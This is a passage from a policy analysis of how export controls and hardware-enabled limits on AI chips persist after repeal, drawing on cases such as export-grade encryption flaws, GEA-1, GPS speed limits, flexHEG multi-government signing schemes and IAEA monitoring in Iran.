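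Old records lose value at different rates. A chip's location from three years ago matters little if the owner has since sold it. A list of how many chips each company owned would stay useful for longer, to both competitors and foreign intelligence services. Workload data is also sensitive because it shows how heavily a company used its machines and roughly when.

A case from October 2026 shows how easily outsiders can find new uses for monitoring data. The security firm Lava searched the internet for servers whose operators had left a different Nvidia tool, DCGM Exporter, open to anyone. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reported that the tool gave out each chip's exact model and unique identifier without a password. Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, a model the United States restricts.

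Operators had installed the tool to watch for overheating and idle machines, and Lava used it to look for possible smuggling. Lava warned that the finding did not establish any export violation, and that an internet address doesn't prove where a machine is, because its owner may be routing traffic through another country. A timed and signed location check would have been better evidence. The unique identifiers may matter more in the long run, since anyone who saw the same identifier twice could track a chip from one owner to the next.

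Lava had also reported a serious flaw in the same tool that let an attacker crash the monitoring, and Nvidia fixed it. This suggests a practical reason to uninstall reporting software after a repeal. If left installed, the software still has access to the server and a connection to the outside, and it becomes more dangerous once its maker stops fixing flaws.

### When Intel closed its checking service

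Intel has already shut down a remote checking service that its customers' chips depended on. The service supported Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors that runs a program in a sealed area of memory called an enclave. A company sending secret data to an enclave on somebody else's computer would first want proof that the processor was genuine and was running the expected program. The processor produced a signed statement, which the company forwarded to Intel's attestation service. Under Intel's older method, called EPID, only Intel could read part of that statement, so nobody else could check it.

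Intel closed the service on 2 April 2025. The processors kept working, and programs already inside enclaves still ran and could access data they had stored on the same machine. But companies could no longer get Intel to check an EPID statement. Any system that required a new check before releasing a password, a key or a customer's data would therefore stop at that step.

Intel published the closure date months in advance and pointed users to a newer method, which lets a data centre do its own checking with certificates obtained from Intel. Switching meant changing software, and some older processors lacked a feature that the newer method requires, so their owners had to buy new hardware or give up remote proof.

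This was a commercial decision about an ageing product with a replacement ready, so it is weak evidence of how a government would close a service after a repeal. The technical pattern would carry over, though. Suppose the Commerce Department ran the landmark servers for location checks and closed them when Congress repealed the Chip Security Act. The chips would keep computing, but a neocloud might still have a contract, insurance policy or loan that required a passing result every month. The neocloud would be in breach through no fault of its own unless the other party dropped the condition or someone else took over the servers.

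## Limits written into technical standards and default settings

A limit can keep appearing in new products after its rule is repealed. This can happen when engineers copy the limit into a technical standard that every maker follows, or when a software company makes it a default setting that most users never change. The best-measured example is the weak encryption that American companies exported in the 1990s.

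### How weak encryption entered the web's security protocol

In the 1990s the United States treated encryption as a munition and limited the strength of the encryption companies could export. Strength depends on the length of the key, the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message. Exported products typically used 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. An eavesdropper with many computers could try them all. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. Browsers and websites at the time usually used RSA to agree on a key, and the export limit for RSA was 512 bits, which is also too short to be safe.

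Browsers and websites had to work across borders. The designers of SSL, the protocol behind secure web addresses (renamed TLS in 1999), therefore included weak "export" methods beside the strong ones. Every secure connection starts with a negotiation:

1. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server picks one of them.
3. The two sides agree on a key by that method and encrypt what follows.

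An American server could connect to a browser sold abroad that supported only the weaker encryption methods allowed for export. When both sides supported a stronger method, they normally used it, and nobody noticed the weak option.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein was suing the government over its export rules while designers were drafting SSL 3, which came out in 1996. If the government had lifted the rules by then, Adrian argues in the 2016 conference talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, one of the security flaws that researchers later found in the protocol would never have existed.

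The government relented in January 2000, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) that companies could export any encryption product to firms, individuals and other non-government customers without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, put the change into the regulations two days later in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

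Companies could now ship strong encryption, but nobody was responsible for removing weak encryption. TLS 1.0 had kept the export methods from SSL a year earlier, and programmers around the world had built them into their software. The usual advice to server operators was to accept every method they could, so that no visitor's browser would fail to connect.

### What the scans found

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could force the browser and server to use weak, export-strength RSA keys, even though both supported strong ones. Breaking a server's weak key cost about $100, and the attacker could then impersonate the site.

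According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015, 15 years after the rules changed. The researchers tested all secure web servers at public internet addresses every day. They had to request the weak method specifically, because a server will pick a better one during a normal visit.

Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar flaw in Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. They had scanned the top million domains in March and found about 539,000 with secure sites, of which 8.4%, or about 45,000, accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

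Default settings explain much of that figure. Diffie-Hellman needs a large prime number that both sides know, and 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit prime, which came with Apache, a popular web server program. Only 8% used anything other than the two most common primes. Few of the sites' owners are likely to have chosen a weak setting on purpose. The shared prime also made the flaw more dangerous, because most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. An attacker could do that work once, in about a week, and use the result against tens of thousands of sites.

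The DROWN attack, announced on 1 March 2016, exploited SSL 2.0, the 1995 version of the protocol. Modern browsers no longer used SSL 2.0, and the internet's standards body had retired it in 2011, but many servers still accepted it. Its export-grade encryption let attackers read modern connections.

Switching off SSL 2.0 did not always protect a server. Organisations often use one key on several machines, so a forgotten mail server that still accepted the old protocol exposed any website sharing its key. Among web servers with trusted certificates, 10% accepted SSL 2.0, but 22% were vulnerable to the DROWN attack. For mail servers on the main mail port, the figures were 18% and 63%. A bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many servers, also meant that a server would sometimes accept SSL 2.0 methods its operator had disabled.

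Adrian and Censys give these figures for the weeks after each announcement:

| Flaw | Servers scanned | At the announcement | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% after a week, 1.8% after a year |
| FREAK | Top million domains | 9.6% | 8.5% after about a week |
| FREAK | All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% after about a week |
| DROWN | Top million domains, trusted certificates | 25% | 15% after 25 days |
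| DROWN | Trusted certificates | 22% | 16% after 25 days |
| DROWN | All secure web servers | 33% | 28% after 25 days |

The three flaws probably did little damage. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that nobody had likely exploited them, except perhaps governments using FREAK, though he worried about what would happen as such attacks became cheaper. The clearer harms were the exposure of many millions of connections and the work of fixing the servers.

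### Removing the weak modes compared with waiting

After 15 years, more than a third of trusted servers still accepted export RSA. One week of publicity then cut that share by 82%. This is good evidence that active removal works much faster than waiting, although the scans don't show how quickly support had been falling before March 2015.

Browser traffic gives a longer record. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) studied 319 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America, between 2012 and 2018. In 2012, more than ten years after the rules changed, the connecting software still offered export encryption methods in 28% of cases. By 2018 the share was about 1%. Kotzias and colleagues attribute the steady decline to growing awareness of the danger.

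Other programs could also bring back old methods. In the days after the FREAK announcement, about 18% of 1.2 million loads of a test page came from vulnerable browsers. Some were Firefox, which didn't have the flaw itself. The probable cause was antivirus software that intercepts secure connections to check them, and Adrian's team confirmed the problem in one such product, Avast.

The week's improvement was uneven. Among the top million domains, support for export RSA fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The most likely explanation is that a few large companies each changed one setting across servers at many addresses, while the owners of individual sites were slower.

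Operators also took longer to deal with DROWN. The share of vulnerable servers fell from 33% to 28% over the first 25 days. Threatpost reported a fall from 33% to 16%, but the first figure seems to cover all servers and the second only trusted ones. Adrian said that fixing FREAK and Logjam meant changing a list of accepted methods, whereas fixing DROWN could mean hunting for old software on another server, perhaps in another country. He also thought fewer people understood the flaw because it was complicated.

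A small share of servers kept accepting export encryption for much longer. Frost, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Examining DES-based Cipher Suite Support within the TLS Ecosystem*, contacted 31.6 million servers between November 2018 and May 2019 and offered each only old encryption methods. They made 673,302 successful connections with 40-bit export encryption. One server could account for several of these, so at most about 2% of the servers accepted it. In Kazakhstan the figure was nearly a third. Kotzias and colleagues found only 677 connections that used export methods in the traffic they recorded in 2018. The two results are compatible because a server may accept a method for years without any client requesting it.

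*SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* (Kopriva, 2025) reported that nearly 423,000 public addresses still accepted SSL 2.0 in February 2025, more than half of them in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. Among popular sites, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found only 106 of the 819,002 that responded still using TLS 1.0, and none using TLS 1.1. But Helme recorded the version each site used, so the crawl doesn't show how many would accept an older one.

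### A weak cipher that kept reaching new phones

Replacing hardware does not necessarily remove old limits. One example is GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data on 2G networks. An expert group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998 under requirements that included being generally exportable under the restrictions of the time. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that its 64-bit key gives only 40 bits of protection, which makes the cipher about 17 million times (2²⁴) easier to break than it should be.

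Researchers concluded that the weakness in GEA-1, an early cellphone encryption algorithm, was deliberate, because a million random variations on its design produced nothing nearly as weak. In TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*, a spokesperson confirmed that export regulations had limited the cipher's strength. Its successor, GEA-2, followed about a year later, when governments were already easing the controls.

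ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues later tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including two iPhones, a Samsung Galaxy and a Huawei. All six still supported GEA-1, and their radio chips came from five different manufacturers.

No network in a survey of 100 operators preferred the cipher GEA-1. According to *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), published by the researchers' university cluster, CASA, the weakness no longer poses a significant threat to users. However, an attacker could use a phone's support for GEA-1 to uncover data that the phone had sent earlier under a stronger cipher.

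These phones all came out after the ban. GEA-1 survived because manufacturers kept putting it into new chips, presumably by reusing earlier designs. They could do so without failing any certification test until January 2021, when the industry's certification body added two tests for GEA-1's absence after the researchers reported the problem.

### Speed and altitude limits in satellite-navigation receivers

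A missile can steer by the same satellite signals as a car, so American arms-export rules covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (18,288 metres) and at 1,000 knots (514 metres per second) or more. A Commerce Department official quoted in Inside GNSS said a small business had to pay at least $2,250 a year in registration fees, even if it exported nothing, and a $250 fee to export an item that sold for $200. Makers of ordinary receivers could avoid these rules and fees by having the firmware stop reporting positions beyond the thresholds.

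Some GPS receiver makers went further than the export rule required and made their receivers cut off above either the altitude or the speed threshold, instead of only above both. High-altitude balloons rise past 60,000 feet at a few metres per second, so these receivers fail on flights the rule didn't cover. Engineers still call these cut-offs "COCOM limits", after a Cold War committee of Western governments that disbanded in 1994.

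The State Department dropped the test in November 2014, and the Commerce Department introduced a threshold of 600 metres per second, 17% higher than the old one, with no altitude limit. For civilian equipment, this threshold applies only to receivers designed or modified for airborne use (Kim, 2022, *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*). The figure comes from an international agreement on missile technology. A further revision moved military receivers to another category. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016), the vast majority of civil receivers fall outside the arms rules.

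These changes did not require manufacturers to alter their receivers, and limits differ between products. The Chinese manufacturer Quectel rates its L86 module to 18,000 metres and 515 metres per second, the old thresholds in round metric numbers. The Swiss manufacturer u-blox rates its M10 modules to 80,000 metres, far above the old altitude threshold, but only to 500 metres per second.

Quectel's figures look like a leftover from the old rule. The u-blox speed is harder to interpret, because a company that sells receivers for aircraft and drones still has a legal reason to stay below 600 metres per second. A published rating may also just be the range the maker tested, with no cut-off in the firmware. The old limits seem to remain in some newer receivers, but these ratings are much weaker evidence than the web scans. Removing the limits would bring in few sales, since cars and phones never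 go that fast.

### What carries over to AI chips

There is little evidence so far that software has preserved the limits of export-limited AI chips. The H800 runs the same Nvidia software as the H100, and a program that spreads work over many chips can check how fast the links between them are instead of assuming they are slow.

A limit is more likely to persist in AI models designed on those chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Part of V3 consists of 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts. To reduce traffic between servers, DeepSeek divided them into eight groups and let each word or word fragment use experts from at most four groups. This restriction still applies when V3 runs on full-speed chips.

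But this is a doubtful example. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside each server, not the network between servers, so DeepSeek might well have made the same choice with H100s. The restriction was also easy to drop. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, borrowed much of V3's design for its 2025 model Kimi K2 but put all the experts in one group.

The phone case matters more for controls that a mandate adds to a chip, such as location checks. By the earlier estimate, old chips fall to 16% of the world's computing power within two years of a repeal, but the control becomes rarer with them only if makers leave it out of new chips. If Nvidia, AMD and other makers agreed on a standard way for chips to answer location checks and kept using the same designs after a repeal, the share of chips with the control would keep rising.

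Nvidia could lift a firmware limit with a few signed releases, so removal should be easier than it was on the web, where very large numbers of operators had to act separately. Such central control can also spread a setting widely. In Helme's crawl, about 44% of the sites that responded now use a key agreement method designed to resist quantum computers, largely because Cloudflare and Google turned it on by default. Many site owners probably never noticed. A default that a company leaves on after a repeal would reach just as many customers.

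Owners of AI chips also have more reason to notice a speed limit. A web server that accepted export keys worked normally, so its operator had no reason to look for them. The owner of a chip held to half speed loses money every day and will complain. Location reporting and unused licence checks are more like the web's weak encryption modes, since they have almost no effect on the owner until something goes wrong.

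Compatibility matters less inside a data centre. A website has to support its visitors' old browsers, but the owner of an AI cluster controls every machine in it and can update them together. A service that checks chips from many makers and generations would face the same problem as a website, and its operators might keep an old protocol running to support a few old chips.

Weak encryption endangered people who had never chosen it, while a slowed-down chip mostly harms its owner. A dormant licence check is more worrying because a bug might let an attacker activate it and stop the chip, much as the OpenSSL bug let servers accept methods that their operators had disabled. Owners can measure a chip's speed, but they can't easily confirm that a licence check has been removed. A certification test would give them that assurance, like the one the phone industry added to confirm that GEA-1 was absent.

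## Rules that several governments control together

Researchers have designed a control for AI chips that no single government could change or end alone. By contrast, one company can end a firmware limit by signing an update, and one agency can end an operating licence by closing its office. The shared control is meant to let rival states make promises about dangerous AI development that the others can check or the chips can enforce. If those states later fell out, their chips might stop working, keep enforcing the last agreed rules or run without restrictions, depending on settings the governments had chosen years earlier.

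### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can read all the data going in and out. The guarantee processor can sign statements about the AI chip's work, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details. It can also enforce a ruleset, the limits the chip is currently under. A ruleset might block any training run above a certain size unless the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities along the way. Governments could change the limits by sending out a signed update.

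The idea is still at the design stage. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* aimed for prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed the guarantee processor as needing research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million.

The enclosure's response to tampering could remain active after a repeal because it doesn't depend on the ruleset. If the sensors detect someone trying to break in, the device wipes its secret keys, and designers may also have it destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That separation could also prevent a signed update from switching it off, so an owner who opened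 the enclosure to repair a chip after a repeal might destroy the chip.

The 2024 memo includes a riskier option, in which a loss of power sets off the destruction. An owner who left such a chip in storage until its battery ran down would lose the chip, even if every government had lifted its rules.

### How governments would sign an update

On an ordinary chip, one maker's signature is enough to approve new firmware. A flexHEG would need *k* signatures from a list of *n* authorised signers:

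1. The guarantee processor computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It checks each signature against the signer's public key, ignoring strangers and anyone who has already signed.
3. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a basic configuration for using this system internationally:

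1. A small group of major states or blocs become approvers. Smaller states might share a place. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Every approver must sign any change to the rules.
3. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, which a clock in the device tracks. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the chip locks.
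4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can sign an extension of the current ones.

The unanimity requirement stops a group of states from writing rules that hurt a rival. The expiry date stops owners from avoiding stricter rules by never updating, and the extension stops a single approver from shutting down everyone's chips. The main drawback is that the approver least worried about a danger can block any new rule against it.

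Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, where a change needs *k* of *n* votes and *k* is less than *n*. A state could then block a change only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. They give the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs three of five votes, a state with two can't block it, because the other three are enough to pass it.

### How an agreement could end

If all the approvers agreed to end the rules, they could sign a final update with an empty ruleset. They would also have to remove the expiry date, or the chips would lock three months later. One file would work for every owner, and owners could load it from a storage device onto chips with no internet connection.

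The final update could also end the governments' power over later updates. *Technical Options* allows an update to change who may sign the next one, so the last update could pass that right to each chip's owner. If it didn't, the governments could still sign new rules, but owners whose firmware no longer expired could ignore them.

The need for unanimity also makes repeal harder, because the veto that protects a state from new rules also lets it block the repeal of old ones. If four of five approvers want to end the rules and the fifth refuses, the four can only extend the old rules or let them expire, which would lock the chips.

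A deadlock over new rules would have a milder effect as long as a majority kept signing extensions. Four signings a year could keep a ruleset in force long after the agreement behind it had broken down. Meanwhile, the rules would go out of date, and so would the chips' security, because every approver must also sign firmware repairs. *Technical Options* suggests requiring fewer signatures for some kinds of update, and designers could include security repairs among them.

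If one state left the agreement, its chips would still enforce the rules, because it couldn't change them without the other approvers. The others couldn't change the rules on their own chips without the departed state's signature either. They could keep signing extensions, but the departed state could copy and use these too, since the same ruleset would normally apply to everyone. Designers could avoid this deadlock by allowing, say, four of the five approvers to remove the fifth, but those four could then also expel a state to impose rules on it.

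The departing state's best option is to make new chips without the guarantee processor. At the growth rate used earlier, more than half of its computing power would be unrestricted after one year. But Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Leaving would be slow for a state with some chip industry and nearly impossible for one without any. Ansari expects the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes such controls possible to end eventually, so leaving should become easier over time.

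If joint control collapsed completely, nobody would sign the updates that keep the chips unlocked. If each update carried a fixed expiry date, every chip would lock on the same day, at most three months later. If each update instead expired a set time after installation, the chips would lock one after another. By the earlier calculation, nearly all AI computing power would be in chips that could lock after four years of a worldwide mandate.

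Governments would have strong reasons to sign a last extension or release, but some would have stronger reasons than others. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver might find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign anything for the others, which would stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

### What a chip does when its rules expire

Locking the chip is only one of several possible responses to an expired ruleset, and each gives power to different people:

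| What happens at expiry | Who gains power | Main danger after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Full lock-down | Any approver whose signature is necessary | All covered chips stop |
| Fallback to a restrictive baseline | Owners of small systems and users of approved models | Large-scale research stops, and flaws in the baseline stay |
| Extension by any one approver | Each approver that wants to keep the current rules | One state can secretly keep old rules for itself |
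| Extension by a majority | Any group large enough to withhold a majority | The group can threaten a lock-down |
| No expiry, and rules that only loosen | Owners | The last rules stay in place for good |

Some people might want every approver to be able to stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that AI development could affect all of humanity, so it should need the consent of all the major parties. That argument is more plausible for chips used in research than for chips running hospitals or power grids, and Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to research chips.

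A less drastic fallback is a baseline ruleset, which would guarantee owners some kinds of computing that no government could later take away. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might let a chip do any work as part of a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Larger systems might run only programs that the authorities had previously signed as safe, such as an approved AI model with its safeguards.

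After a collapse, a hospital could keep using its approved model, but nobody would be left to approve a newer one. A company training large models would have to stop. The baseline would also be hard to repair, because owners could decline any update to it. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too difficult for the first flexHEGs and doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

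If any single approver could extend the current rules, the chips would keep running as long as one government was willing to sign. But if all the approvers agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old, looser rules and use it in its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Attestation could show which version a chip was running, but a state might avoid this check by claiming that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that nobody could secretly sign two conflicting versions.

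Requiring a majority makes such cheating harder but lets a group coerce the others. With three approvers, any two could refuse to extend the rules unless the third met their demands. This would lock the two's own chips as well, so their threat would be most credible if they depended less on those chips than the third did or had a large stock without guarantee processors.

The last option, a ratchet, lets rules become looser but never stricter. Designers could achieve it by removing the expiry date, since owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom. Governments would have to start with strict rules, perhaps banning all work above a moderate size and adding exceptions as they learned what was safe. If the approvers stopped cooperating in the first year, the chips would keep nearly all their original restrictions, and no one government could lift them.

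Petrie and colleagues describe another arrangement that expires without anyone having to act. An owner commits its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period, and nobody, including the owner, can cancel the commitment early. Other states can check that the commitment exists, and each side can renew on condition that the other does. If the parties renew some time before the old commitment runs out, a state that plans to leave has to reveal it in advance. If relations break down, the restrictions on each chip end on a known date.

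The type of clock can also affect which states still have usable chips after a collapse. *Technical Options* allows the device to count working cycles instead of real time. An idle chip would then get no closer to its expiry, so a state that expected a collapse could save up unused chips and run them after its rivals' chips had locked.

### Why checking may end more evenly than restriction

Governments could also use flexHEGs only to check how owners use their chips. The chips would sign statements about their use but would not block anything. A state that wanted to leave would stop providing statements, and its chips would keep working at full speed. IAPS suggests that checks developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements. In that case, a country that repealed its export rule and removed the checks might also lose its means of proving to other states that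 it was keeping an agreement.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a checking-only agreement would probably end more evenly than one with a ruleset. If state A secretly breaks a checking-only agreement and state B notices, B can start its own unrestricted work immediately, so A's head start is only the time B took to notice.

If governments A and B control a ruleset together, A might spend years secretly finding a way around the restrictions. When B notices, B's own chips will still be enforcing them. B can't lift the restrictions without A's signature, and it may need months to find its own way around them. A's advantage is largest if it has found a software flaw that removes the restrictions from many chips at once. If A has to open each enclosure by hand, it will progress more slowly and B will have more time.

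Designers could reduce this imbalance by letting each approver release the chips in its own territory after a notice period of, say, 30 days. But the rules would then bind a state for only 30 days after it decided to leave, which would remove much of the reason for having them.

The opposite danger is that an agreement fails and states rush to use the methods it prohibited. A checking-only agreement leaves every state with a large amount of unrestricted computing power, which it could immediately turn to those methods. Aarne and Petrie expect that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. A ruleset would slow it down, because most chips would still be under the old limits.

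Aarne and Petrie also identify a case that favours a ruleset. If a state could win a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours, the others would have no time to respond, so only chips that prevented the violation would help. In 2025 they thought this scenario was not particularly plausible.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rival states would keep an agreement. Each state can keep to it or secretly break it, and once the other state notices, both race to develop AI without limits. The model gives keeping the agreement a value of 1. Losing the race has a value of 0, and so does a catastrophe that harms both sides. It has three other quantities:

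- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

The expected value of breaking the agreement is the product of the value of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Neither state gains by breaking it as long as:

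U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. The agreement holds unless a state thinks breaking it first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning.

The threshold changes considerably with the other two values:

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 30% chance |
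|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always holds |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Where the threshold is below 0.5, breaking the agreement pays even if it brings no head start at all.

Suppose in the model that the first state to break a checking-only agreement has a 60% chance of winning, while one with a secret way around a ruleset has an 80% chance. With the other values from the example, breaking the checking-only agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 and breaking the ruleset is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so only the ruleset would be worth breaking. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures.

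In the model, the danger created by the rush can make the checking-only agreement look more stable. If the rush raised the probability of catastrophe to 30%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.63. This result is reasonable if leaders weigh the danger before they leave. But governments also leave agreements because of an election or a quarrel over something else, and the extra danger would then do harm without having deterred anyone.

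The model has several other weaknesses, most of which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. It assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, although most states would rather lose a race than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, making the agreement easier to break. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state with a huge lead could slow down and take fewer risks.

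The inputs are uncertain too. The 10% chance of catastrophe is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure than the survey's because the researchers were not asked to assume an uncontrolled race. The value of 1.5 for winning is a judgement about how much states want dominance. If the value is 2 or more, states would be strongly tempted to break the agreement unless catastrophe is also more likely.

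Aarne and Petrie also write, incorrectly, that an agreement always holds if the probability of catastrophe, P(doom), is greater than 1 ÷ U(W). Their own formula gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W), so if U(W), the value of winning, is 3, P(doom) must exceed 67%, not 33%. This error doesn't affect the 0.74 example.

The same formula applies to a state deciding whether to join. Under the example's values, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning the race would stay out, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than 1. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17%, or if its rivals offered enough concessions.

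### Monitoring equipment in Iran

The closest real case of monitoring equipment outlasting an agreement is in Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with six governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the limits. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later, but most of the monitoring continued until February 2021, when Iran gave notice that it would stop the voluntary measures, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

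Two days before the deadline, Iran and the agency agreed to keep the equipment running for up to three months. The cameras kept recording, but the footage stayed in Iran. The Pioneer reported that Iran promised to hand it over if it got relief from sanctions and to erase it if it didn't. The two sides extended the arrangement by one month, and then it lapsed. The Iran Primer reported that Iran did not say whether it would keep saving the footage. In September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the cameras' storage, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran agrees to continued surveillance of nuclear sites* (2021).

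IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes how fragile the monitoring in Iran was. The equipment needed servicing every three months, so Iran could end the monitoring by refusing a visit. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed new cameras there in December, but the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in between.

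On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to remove the monitoring equipment that Iran's basic safeguards agreement, a separate legal duty, did not require. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras, an online monitor of uranium enrichment at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant. They stored everything at the sites under IAEA seal. About 40 other cameras stayed in place, according to Dawn's *Iran's removal of cameras may deal 'fatal blow' to nuclear talks*.

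The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. Five months later, it still had not reinstalled it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that a new baseline for the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. The agency would first have to compare 15 months of sealed recordings with Iran's own records, and no recordings existed for the period after June 2022.

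The monitoring equipment never restricted anything, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, while the cameras were still running. An agreement on AI chips that provided only for checking would have the same weakness. Iran's gradual exit also fits poorly with Aarne and Petrie's model, in which one side breaks the agreement and the other abandons it as soon as it notices. Iran kept much of the monitoring in place for almost three years after the American withdrawal, then left it partly suspended for another 16 months.

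The agency has since lost far more monitoring than the removed cameras provided. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November 2026 that inspectors had not had access to key nuclear sites since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025. War and the loss of access explain this gap in monitoring, so it is poor evidence about the effect of removing monitoring equipment.

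AI chips could keep better records when an agreement breaks down, because the monitor would be inside the machine it was monitoring. *Technical Options* calls for enough memory in the guarantee processor to store months of logs. Two states that suspended a checking-only agreement could let their chips go on recording, encrypt the logs and open them only if they returned to the deal. But the owner would still have the chips and could withhold or destroy any with embarrassing logs. Keeping the logs would make sense only while both sides thought they might return.

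## Legal duties that remain after a rule is withdrawn

In November 2026 the US government formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would. Foreign owners of AI chips gained little freedom from the repeal, because older export rules still applied to them, the repealing document added a new one, and their contracts with suppliers hadn't changed. US law may also stop an owner from removing a limit that no rule requires any more, though courts haven't yet considered that question for a chip.

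### The slow end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured one. It also covered model weights, the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine how it responds. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

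Two days before that deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In the web version the department "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated a day earlier it was only "initiating" one. The department later confirmed the PDF's wording, telling the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

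In the meantime, officials had orders not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS announced no change to the controls that predated the rule. Companies still needed licences to ship advanced chips to China, most of the Middle East, and any company with a Chinese parent.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department could suspend a rule this way. A year after the press release, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it counted as a new rule, which could not take effect until the department submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected the decision to have little practical effect because GAO can't make BIS enforce the rule. Another firm, Pillsbury, concluded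 that companies would have to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

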